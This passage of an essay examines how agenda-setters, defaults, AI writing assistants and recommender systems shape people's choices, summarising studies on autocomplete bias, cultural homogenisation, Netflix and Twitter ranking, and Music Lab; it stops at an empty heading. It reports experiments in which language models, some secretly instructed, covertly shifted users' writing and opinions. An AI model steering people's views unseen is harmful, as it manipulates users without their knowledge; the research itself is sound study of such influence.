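A setter can gain even more from a group that decides by majority vote if she can make one proposal after another. Suppose three voters hold 30 coins each and the setter has none. She first proposes 35, 35 and 0 for the voters and 20 for herself, and the first two voters approve. Next she proposes 40, 0 and 1, which leaves her 49, and the first and third voters approve. Then she proposes 0, 1 and 2, which leaves her 87 of the 90 coins, and the second and third voters approve.

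Looking ahead might not save these short-sighted voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modelled voters who look ahead and a setter who can't commit to future proposals. In a wide range of cases, including the division of a fixed sum, the setter still got her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was. The listener is safe from this trick because she would have to approve every step herself, but a committee voting on a school's reading list might not be.

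### Defaults and order

In these models, people compare every offer carefully with the alternative. In real life, they often accept a default, which is whatever they get if they do nothing, such as the next song a streaming service plays automatically.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. Making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a large effect for such a small change. The true average may be lower, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The effect also varied a great deal between studies. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

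The order of a list also influences people's choices, even when they are experts. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. Readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top.

An AI assistant that finishes people's sentences uses both effects. It usually shows one suggestion, right where the writer is looking. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," said a participant in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). The writer can reject a suggestion just by continuing to type. If the freedom to reject suggestions were enough to protect writers, these assistants should have little influence on what people write.

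### Suggestions that people could ignore

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side and did not tell the writers.

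The writers wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about one in four accepted no suggestions. But independent judges found that each group's posts had moved towards its assistant's side by about half a standard deviation.

The writers' opinions also moved, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on opinions was about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

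The fastest writers moved the most, perhaps because paid volunteers will accept anything that helps them finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, plenty of time for the five sentences required, still moved by about a third of a standard deviation. Few people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided, and even among writers whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% did.

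The researchers had chosen a topic on which few people have fixed views, which probably made opinions easier to shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a follow-up from March 2026 with more than 2,500 people, on topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. A warning modelled on the ones chatbots display didn't prevent this shift.

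Some of these writers may have quite reasonably changed their minds after reading a good argument, but Jakesch and colleagues doubt that arguments explain the whole effect. If arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have drifted towards the assistant's side as they wrote, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. Also, someone who reads only one side's arguments while believing the selection is balanced isn't in a good position to judge them.

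To find out how the influence works, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Several had been planning a sentence when a suggestion appeared, and stopped to read it. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own answer to the question. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others disagreed with a suggestion and argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

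Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds of writing about a topic, such as loneliness, were 3.97 times as high among people who had seen at least one suggestion on it as among people who had seen none. The odds were 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves.

These numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone who had already started a sentence about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about it. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since people were assigned to them at random. Compared with people who wrote alone, people with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness. They all felt free to reject any idea, and they were, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

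### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

Most writing assistants aren't instructed to favour particular views, but their suggestions can still be biased. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o, whose first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

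The Indian writers mostly ignored the AI's suggestions of Christmas. Without AI, 12.5% of them wrote about it, and with AI, 13.9% did. Their style changed more. The average similarity score between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

The researchers compared AI users in each country with writers in the other country who didn't use AI, to see which group's style had shifted. AI brought Indians closer to the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans closer to the Indians' by only 0.12. Better grammar didn't explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

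One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but added family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". The second description is accurate but could fit Christmas almost as well. A writer can easily see when an assistant has named the wrong festival, but she is less likely to object to a bland sentence about the right one, so she has little power over that part of the result. The experiment suggests that people resist an assistant's bias best when they can see it, though only 24 Indians wrote without AI.

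Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found something similar on a much larger scale. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each participant, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

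The writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. More than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written. On a scale of 0 to 100, these readers rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions and the writers 7.8 points more confident. They also found the AI versions much more informative. The writers had said they would welcome clearer and more informative writing but wouldn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

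When writers preferred the AI's version, just over half of them said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI may well have expressed what some of them meant, such as those who struggle to put a strong view into words. But a writer already knows what she meant, so she may not notice that a stranger would think someone more extreme wrote the AI's paragraph.

In a second study, with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they edited the paragraphs and chose between versions much as the others did. They may have thought the clearer prose was worth sounding more extreme, or been unable to tell which sentences the warning applied to.

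### Do rival generators leave nobody in control?

Each of these experiments gave people one assistant at a time. Outside the laboratory, people can switch to another company's chatbot, tell a chatbot how to write, or use an open model, which anyone can download and alter. This could suggest that nobody controls the options, and Romer and Rosenthal's model partly supports that view, because in it the setter's power comes from the lack of competing proposals.

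Competition helps only if the rivals differ in the way that matters. If ten stations all play 80% new songs, the listener gains nothing by switching between them. Röttger and colleagues compared three models on 29 measures, such as how confident or friendly a writer seemed, and no two models shifted readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions on any measure. Across the 20 measures with a scale of 0 to 100, the average shift was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. DeepSeek releases open models, so openness alone doesn't remove the shift. The similarity between the three models fits the earlier finding that rival models often give similar answers.

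Competition for users might even preserve the lean. Röttger and colleagues trained software to score drafts by how faithfully they conveyed the writer's position, then had it pick the best of several. The chosen drafts made opinions seem less exaggerated, but writers were less willing to accept them. A company that fixed the problem this way could lose customers to one that didn't. The two music stations ended up near 50% because the listener could hear how many songs were new, but writers can't see how readers perceive them, so they have no reason to switch to the more faithful assistant.

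Custom instructions have a mixed record. Röttger and colleagues found no significant difference when they added 113 words telling the models to preserve the writer's position. But while preparing their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text before the cursor gave it an Indian context. People can probably correct a model's slant when they can name what is missing. Asking for a paragraph that strangers won't misread is harder. Many assistants built into email programs and word processors don't let users give instructions.

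Open models are more useful as a fallback. A company can change or withdraw its chatbot, but it can't take back a model people have already downloaded. If someone can get decent results from that model, a company has to offer her something at least as good. Few people will retrain a model themselves, but a newspaper or a writers' association could do it for them.

Options can be biased even if nobody controls them. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a group exercises power when it creates barriers to public debate, even unconsciously. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that their idea of a "nondecision" fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. His distinction is useful for AI because control and bias need different remedies. The company with the music station was deliberately exploiting the listener's poor alternatives, so a better rival would force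 it to change its offer. Nobody seems to have planned for GPT-4o to make descriptions of Diwali blander. Writers who don't notice the change won't switch assistants because of it, so a rival gains nothing by avoiding it until someone measures the bias and tells writers which assistant has less.

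## What is left to choose when recommenders filter out almost everything?

A writer who dislikes her AI assistant's suggestion can type her own sentence. Someone scrolling through a video app has far fewer alternatives. She can search for a video if she already knows what to look for. Otherwise she can choose only among the videos the app's recommender shows her, which are a tiny fraction of those available.

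### From 100 million videos to 20

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has more than 400 million users a day and a recommender that works with more than 100 million items, according to *PROMISE* (2026). No system could examine all of these closely in the moment before a screen loads, so recommenders narrow the catalogue in stages. ByteDance's *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes the usual ones, which together take a few hundred milliseconds:

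1. Retrieval picks a few thousand candidates from the whole catalogue. A common method turns each user and each item into a list of numbers, then fetches the items whose numbers best match the user's.
2. Pre-ranking gives every candidate a quick score and keeps a few hundred.
3. Final ranking scores those more carefully, using more detail about the user and the item together, and puts them in order.

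Many companies then reorder the list to serve other aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) mentions diversity, fairness and making money. The user sees only the top of the reordered list.

Companies train these stages mostly on records of what users did. Ranking models commonly predict whether someone will click on an item or how long they will spend on it. Netflix also learns from viewers' thumbs up or down, as Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

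The company's aims influence recommendations as early as retrieval. ByteDance's shopping recommender had a main retrieval model for clicks and orders, and separate ones to promote discovery or advertising. The new version merges them into a single model with a setting that can shift it towards different business aims without retraining.

Retrieval, the first stage of a recommender, filters out most items, and it has to use the crudest methods because it has the most to process. *RADAR* (2025) reports that retrieval on video platforms misses many videos that users would have found highly engaging. Later stages can't recover those videos.

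To compare the recommender's part with the viewer's, we can count how many times each of them halves the pool. Going from N items to n takes log₂(N ÷ n) halvings. Suppose an app narrows 100 million videos to 20 and the viewer picks one:

| Step | Videos left | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2,000 | 15.6 |
| Pre-ranking | 200 | 3.3 |
| Final ranking | 20 | 3.3 |
| The viewer's pick | 1 | 4.3 |

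The recommender halves the pool about 22 times and the viewer about 4 times.

Halvings measure how much the recommender and the viewer each narrow the pool, but not how much the narrowing helps her. A filter that discarded videos at random could also halve the pool 22 times, and she would be much worse off. If one video in 10,000 would delight her, a screen of 20 random videos would include one only about once in 500 screens. Her own choice isn't worth much unless something first filters the pool to suit her.

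The share of filtering done by the recommender varies a lot between services. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, and most people who use its recommendations choose from the top 25. For them, the recommender halves the pool about eight times to reach 25 titles, and the viewer halves it between four and five more times to reach one. But people at studios and Netflix had already decided which shows to make and buy, so the catalogue was small before any software filtered it.

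### Do people's past choices do the filtering?

A defender of human choice can fairly object that the recommender learned from people what to discard. If it drops a video from a viewer's feed because people like her stopped watching similar ones, those people indirectly made part of the selection. Her own choices today would also influence what it shows her tomorrow.

The best evidence for this comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of two million users' choices and checked it against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent. They estimated that engagement, roughly how often people watch something, would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random and by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone. So the recommendations seem to partly reflect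 individual tastes.

They also looked at why someone who gets a recommendation for a title on Netflix is more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who are already inclined to watch them. Another 42% came from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually strong effect. The remaining 7% was the effect a recommendation has on anyone, though that effect alone triples an average user's chance of watching.

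These figures suggest that the recommender follows people's tastes about as much as it changes what they watch. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, don't claim to have measured how much better off it made viewers.

"What people did" can also be measured in several ways. Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, cites a comparison of the articles that people read on the BBC's website with those they shared. They read most about accidents and disasters but shared most about social welfare and science and technology, perhaps because sharing lets people show others what they care about. A recommender trained on reading would therefore show more accidents and less science than one trained on sharing. Both would follow people's choices, but the company would have decided which choices to train on.

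These records mostly leave out people's reasons. A woman may watch a video about an extreme diet to the end because she finds it appalling, and her record will look the same as that of someone who admires the diet. YouTube has begun to let viewers type a prompt saying what they want and get a home feed to match it, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*. The feature is open only to signed-in viewers in the United States who use it in English, and a prompt expires after 30 days without use.

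### What happens to variety

A recommender can make each person's viewing more varied while making different people's viewing more alike. For example, if ten friends from different countries each watch only films from their own country, a recommender that gets them all to try the same Korean thriller does both. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes this pattern and notes that studies of how recommenders affect variety often conflict.

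Part of the conflict may arise because recommenders keep changing. The experiment by Aridor and colleagues followed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix made during that time. The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

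The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares, which gives a high number when a few titles dominate. Concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for viewing. The number of different titles people watched rose by 1.2%, and the time they spent watching rose by 0.37%. So variety increased both for individuals and for the audience as a whole, unlike with the ten friends.

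Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by how much a recommender can infer about each title. If it can't predict who would like a less popular film, it recommends a hit instead. Better methods infer more from the same data, so they match moderately popular films to the right viewers. Films that hardly anyone has watched still have too little data for this.

All the researchers worked for Netflix. Their experiment compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show what people would watch without any recommender. It does give a reason to doubt that recommenders inevitably push everyone towards the same few hits, but it is less reassuring for minority tastes. If AI systems add a great many items that nobody has watched yet, most of them will be in the part of the catalogue where the improvements had the least effect.

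A recommender can also be wrong about people's tastes for a long time without detecting the error. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told people to rest. In the week of the campaign, late-night use in the boosted group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

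The researchers think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked videos with celebrities. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign accidentally provided that data, and afterwards the recommender gave more weight to related videos. Novelty could explain some of the rise during the campaign, but it doesn't easily explain why the feeds changed later.

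These users had always been free to pick whatever they liked from their feeds, but their picks hadn't corrected the mistake because they couldn't click on videos the feeds didn't show. The platform's staff, who wanted the opposite result, had to decide to correct it. It is doubtful that more celebrity videos at 3 a.m. did the users any good, since engagement is a poor measure of what people want.

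Such decisions can move a lot of attention. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post on what AI has done for its apps, attributes a 7% increase in views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos to ranking changes in the last quarter of 2025.

### When new work arrives faster than anyone can try it

A new song or video has no record of clicks, so a recommender can't use people's behaviour to predict who will like it. This is called the cold-start problem. The recommender can make a prediction from the item itself, such as from its images or text, but to learn more it has to show the item to somebody.

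It takes many showings to tell a good new video from a typical one. Suppose 2% of viewers save a typical video and 4% save a good one. After 100 showings, the typical video will have about 2 saves, give or take 1.4, and the good one about 4, give or take 2, so luck could easily reverse their order. After 1,000 showings, they will have about 20 and 40, give or take 4 and 6, and the difference is clear.

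If an app can spare 500 million showings a day for such tests, it can give 500,000 new videos 1,000 showings each. If AI tools raise uploads to 5 million a day, the app can either give 1,000 showings to a tenth of them or give 100 showings to all of them and learn little about each. Such an increase is plausible, because AI-made tracks already make up about half of the new music on Deezer.

Pinterest, where people save and share pictures, has already passed that point. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, report that the company can't even index everything that people upload each day, let alone try it all. Before any user has seen a new item, a model predicts how many viewers will respond well to it. The system then updates this prediction as responses come in:

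estimate = (predicted rate × N + good responses) ÷ (N + showings)

N sets how many showings the prediction counts for. If the model predicts a rate of 1% and N is 100, then three good responses in the first 50 showings raise the estimate to 4 ÷ 150, or about 2.7%. The system tries the items with the highest estimates. It drops an item when even an optimistic estimate is too low, or when the item has done well enough that it no longer needs help. An item with a poor prediction may never get its first 50 showings, in which case people's choices contributed to its failure only through the older data that trained the model.

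Gudmundsson and colleagues also found that the whole system favoured old items. Its models relied heavily on past popularity and underestimated new items, so the system showed them less often and collected even less data about them, while established providers got further ahead.

The company has reduced this bias. It now randomly hides some of the popularity data during training, so the model has to rely more on the items themselves. It also gives a bonus to items that few people have seen. These and other changes since 2024 have increased showings of new items by 350%, and the number of successful providers nearly doubled in a year. New items also brought people back more often. A company can evidently give newcomers a better chance through its recommender when it wants to.

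Recommenders can also give new items too generous a chance. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) criticises a common method that initially treats a new item as equally likely to succeed or fail. On many platforms, successes are far rarer than that, so the method shows weak items too often and takes longer to find strong ones. Many mediocre AI-made uploads would make successes rarer still. Human playlist editors can spot a good song before it has any listeners, but they have time for only a few songs.

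The choice of test audience also matters for unusual work. A song that one listener in 1,000 would adore will probably find about one admirer if it is played to 1,000 random listeners, so it will look like a failure. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Gao and Bhadury, 2025) proposes finding the best users for each new item, whereas most recommenders find the best items for each user. In live tests at Google, a simple version of this method found more suitable audiences for new items and left users more satisfied with them. The method still has to guess who the admirers are, which is hardest for work unlike anything before it.

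### Feeds that make what they recommend

A company could avoid the cold-start problem by generating each video for the person who is about to watch it. Koebler (2026) reports in *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* that Google has applied for a patent on a channel that would do this. The system would use what Google knows about a viewer, including what he has watched, to generate shows starring him, and would insert advertisements. Someone who had watched cricket highlights might see himself cheering in the stands. Koebler cautions that technology companies regularly patent things they never build.

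Making videos and recommending them are more separate in the AI video feeds that companies have launched. OpenAI's Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, went viral in autumn 2025, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for developers' access.

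OpenAI's decision to discontinue Sora does not clearly show that viewers rejected it, so it is weak support for the argument about human choice. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes the app's popularity as brief, but also reports that Sora used a great deal of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. Meta had meanwhile launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its AI app, according to techyes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*.

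Advertising has gone further. Koebler reports that Meta lets advertisers use AI to make many slightly different versions of an ad, and that Meta's software shows each version to the people most likely to react to it.

A feed that generated everything on demand could serve some minority tastes better than any catalogue. A viewer who wants detective stories set among medieval beekeepers wouldn't have to wait until enough other people wanted them too. But she would have no pool of existing videos to narrow down. She could keep watching, stop, or skip to another video from the same generator.

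Her choices would also affect culture differently. If nobody else ever sees her video, nobody else can take it up, so it disappears even if she loved it. Only the company's record of her tastes and the generator's way of making videos would carry over. People could still put pressure on the company by leaving for a rival, but they would be choosing between companies rather than stories.

### Does volume matter if people like one message better?

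The LessWrong commenter who brought up Voltaire thought that human preferences could prevail even if groups friendly to humans funded only 1% of the AI systems that make content and groups friendly to AI funded the rest. This assumes that, beyond some point, more money hardly makes content more engaging.

It is plausible that the gains from making more attempts eventually level off, because a song can be only so catchy and people have only so many hours to fill in an evening. But this may happen late. If quality follows a bell curve, as in the example of the baker's recipes, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 improves the best one by another 1.3 standard deviations, which is still a noticeable advantage.

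Even with full saturation, people can compare the messages only if both reach them. If an app filled its 20 places at random from everything on offer, about 82% of screens would contain nothing from the human-friendly side. Even if people picked that side's videos twice as often per showing as the others, those videos would get only about 2% of all picks.

A recommender that learns from people's picks changes this. If the app fills each new round of screens in proportion to what people picked in the last one, the odds of seeing a human-friendly video double every round, and after seven rounds such videos take up more than half of the places. They wouldn't run out either, since 1% of 100 million videos is a million, far more than anyone could watch. On these assumptions, the commenter is right that volume doesn't matter.

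But only 1 in 100 new uploads would be human-friendly, and the app would have to try some new uploads. Suppose it reserves 10% of the places for new uploads, chosen at random. If people pick human-friendly videos twice as often as other videos when shown them, human-friendly videos settle at about 80% of the places. If people pick them only 5% more often, human-friendly videos settle at about 2%, even though people prefer them.

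The commenter's own example suggests that the smaller preference may be more realistic, since the aristocrats put wit before message. When two videos are equally funny, the message can decide which one a viewer picks, but a tired viewer may barely notice which is better for humanity's prospects. The recommender would then record what she watched but not whether she agreed with it.

People can get around a recommender by following a creator they trust or asking a friend. Still, about 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations, so most of the competition for people's attention would take place within recommendations.

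The argument also assumes that the company lets what people like determine what others can find. In December 2026, Meta announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled, realistic AI-generated content on Facebook and Instagram, and stop recommending repeat posters to new people (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). If Meta enforces the rule, it could protect people from a flood of fakes even if they click on them. A platform with other priorities could instead sell the places on the screen, and the groups with 99% of the money could then buy most of them.

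## Do people pick what serves them?

Even if every message reached people and their picks alone decided what spread, those picks might not serve them, even in the narrow sense of giving them what they like. People often pick a song because others have picked it, so whether a song becomes a hit may depend more on its first few listeners than on anyone's taste.

### How much of a hit is luck?

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads showed how appealing each song was on its own.

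The others could also see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads and showed only its own counts, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random order. The second time, people who saw the download counts got a list with the most downloaded song at the top. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) report that people had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song when the order was random, and almost a 50% chance when it was at the top. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7% in random order and 5% in the sorted list.

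Showing people download counts made the songs' success more unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. In the second experiment it was 0.19 among people who saw no counts, and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds where people saw them. List position may explain part of the difference, since people also favour whatever comes first when the order has nothing to do with popularity.

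Success also became harder to predict. Very appealing songs rarely flopped and very unappealing ones rarely became hits, but otherwise a song could do well in one world and badly in another.

When the researchers repeated the sorted version with 2,930 mostly older people, success was more predictable. Those who saw the counts listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 before. Salganik and Watts suspect that people now listened to enough songs to notice the appealing ones. It is easier to find those among 48 songs than among the millions on a streaming service.

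### Does the better song win in the end?

In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts eventually swapped the songs' download counts, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded, the second most the second least, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, looked at the same data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. People downloaded the falsely promoted songs more than they otherwise would have, but not enough to keep them ahead for good. In every pair of swapped songs where the lie had favoured the less appealing one, its advantage shrank. By the second half of the experiment, the best song was already beating the worst again, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

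His explanation is simple. A worse option can keep its lead only if

chance that the next person picks it ≥ its share of past picks

Suppose 15% of people would choose a certain song over another if they didn't know how popular either was, but by luck 95% of the first listeners chose it. If the next listeners give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. That is far more than 15% but less than 95%, so the song's lead shrinks. The listeners after them see that smaller lead, and fewer of them choose the song.

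He also split the original Music Lab downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the ranking by downloads was closer to the ranking by appeal in the later half. With the songs in random order, the average correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as it would have been if nobody had seen the counts. With the sorted list it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, when 0.75 was possible, so the download ranking moved toward the appeal ranking more slowly where popular songs were also easier to find.

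Van de Rijt then ran his own experiment, in which people chose between pairs of pictures, songs, imaginary presidential candidates and so on. He gave the less popular option in each of seven pairs a fake lead of about 93%. In all seven, the better option overtook it.

But he also tried a version in which people saw only what two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If those two had picked the same thing, the newcomer got it automatically. With a 93% lead, only about 13% of newcomers had a choice at first. The worse option stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs, the ones about presidential candidates and environmental measures. A feed that shows people mainly what is already popular resembles this version more than the one where people could always see both options.

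So people seem fairly good at resisting the crowd when they can easily find the alternatives. However, a "better" song in these experiments is only one that more people choose when they choose alone, and nobody measured whether the winning songs benefited listeners.

### When makers can see what is popular

Listeners at Music Lab couldn't change the songs, but in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues had 1,008 people both choose and make pictures. Each picture was a 16 by 16 grid of black or white squares. Each person saw up to 12 recent pictures, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 squares, and added the result to the collection. They aimed to make a picture that later participants would pick. The researchers ran 128 collections for 60 rounds, and in half of them people could see how often others had picked each picture.

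When people could see how popular the pictures were, the pictures in a collection were more alike, and collections took longer to move away from the picture they started with. The researchers estimate that people followed popularity in 26% of their choices, compared with 5% when they couldn't see it. Most of these choices replaced random ones. The share of choices based on the picture itself was about the same, at 45% and 49%.

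People also made more cautious changes. They were more likely to extend an existing pattern and less likely to turn a picture into something completely different. For the first 48 rounds, other people rated the results as less beautiful and less creative than pictures from the collections without popularity information.

In the last 12 rounds, this difference shrank and may have reversed, although the reversal could easily have been due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large changes help while the pictures are poor, because almost anything is an improvement, but do damage once the pictures are good. If so, caution would slow progress at first but protect good work later. In DarwinTunes, by contrast, the program kept breaking up the listeners' favourites.

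The experiment matters for AI because companies can also see what is popular. If they all build on the same hits, people will have a narrower choice, even though the companies followed people's picks at every step.

### Clicks and second thoughts

What people pick in the moment may also differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

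Twitter ranked tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. Its tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when the newest tweets came first. But when Milli and colleagues asked people about the tweets, they liked the ranked ones only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier.

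Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, because people may give answers that make them look good. Wanting to look good could explain some of the gap, but it's less clear why it would lower people's ratings of political tweets and not of tweets in general, unless people are ashamed of enjoying political anger. Even then, they would be clicking on something they didn't endorse.

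In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. They then measured which values the posts in each person's feed expressed. Posts from accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30). But among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote the ones that didn't match (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly.

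The mismatch may come from treating all reactions as signs of approval. Posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and the data on reactions came from only 149 people.

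This partly supports the argument about human choice. Reposting is the closest thing on X to taking up a cultural variant and passing it on, and reposts fitted people's values best. People's reposts seem to reflect what they endorse more reliably than their clicks do, so their choices might serve them much better if companies gave more weight to the deliberate ones.

What people endorse isn't always good for them, though. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what people said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the reordering dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Many people would approve of such a feed, but it might leave them with a worse understanding of their neighbours.

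### Why watching more can mean enjoying it less

A company might sincerely want to please its users and still misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

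In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive part of a person goes on to watch the next video whenever the current one grabs her. When a video doesn't grab her, a more thoughtful part decides whether to stay on the app. The thoughtful part also decides whether to open the app at all, and in the model only this part's satisfaction counts as her real benefit.

Suppose a viewer wants to watch ten videos on average. Each of these is worth 2 points to her, and every video she watches costs 1 point of time. If a fraction p of videos grab her, then after she has had enough, she will watch on average

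extra videos = p ÷ (1 − p)

The company could now improve its videos so that she wants more of them, or make them harder to stop watching:

| | Videos watched | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 10, half of videos grab her | 11 | 9 |
| Wants 18, half of videos grab her | 19 | 17 |
| Wants 10, 90% of videos grab her | 19 | 1 |

Both changes raise the number of videos she watches from 11 to 19, so the company's viewing figures would look equally good, even though one change nearly doubles her benefit and the other almost eliminates it. If 92% of videos grabbed her, she would watch more than 21 and be worse off than if she had never opened the app. She would then do best to quit, even though she was watching more than ever. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

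Quitting protects her from a net loss but doesn't get her the better videos. The company could learn which videos those are by asking her, or by noticing whether she comes back willingly. A generator makes the problem worse if it learns only from viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues compared choosing from a vast supply of content to having a host who could engineer crisps precisely enough to maximise how many a guest ate. A company that generates each video for its viewer could come closer to actually engineering what she watches.

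### When everyone picks something and wishes it didn't exist

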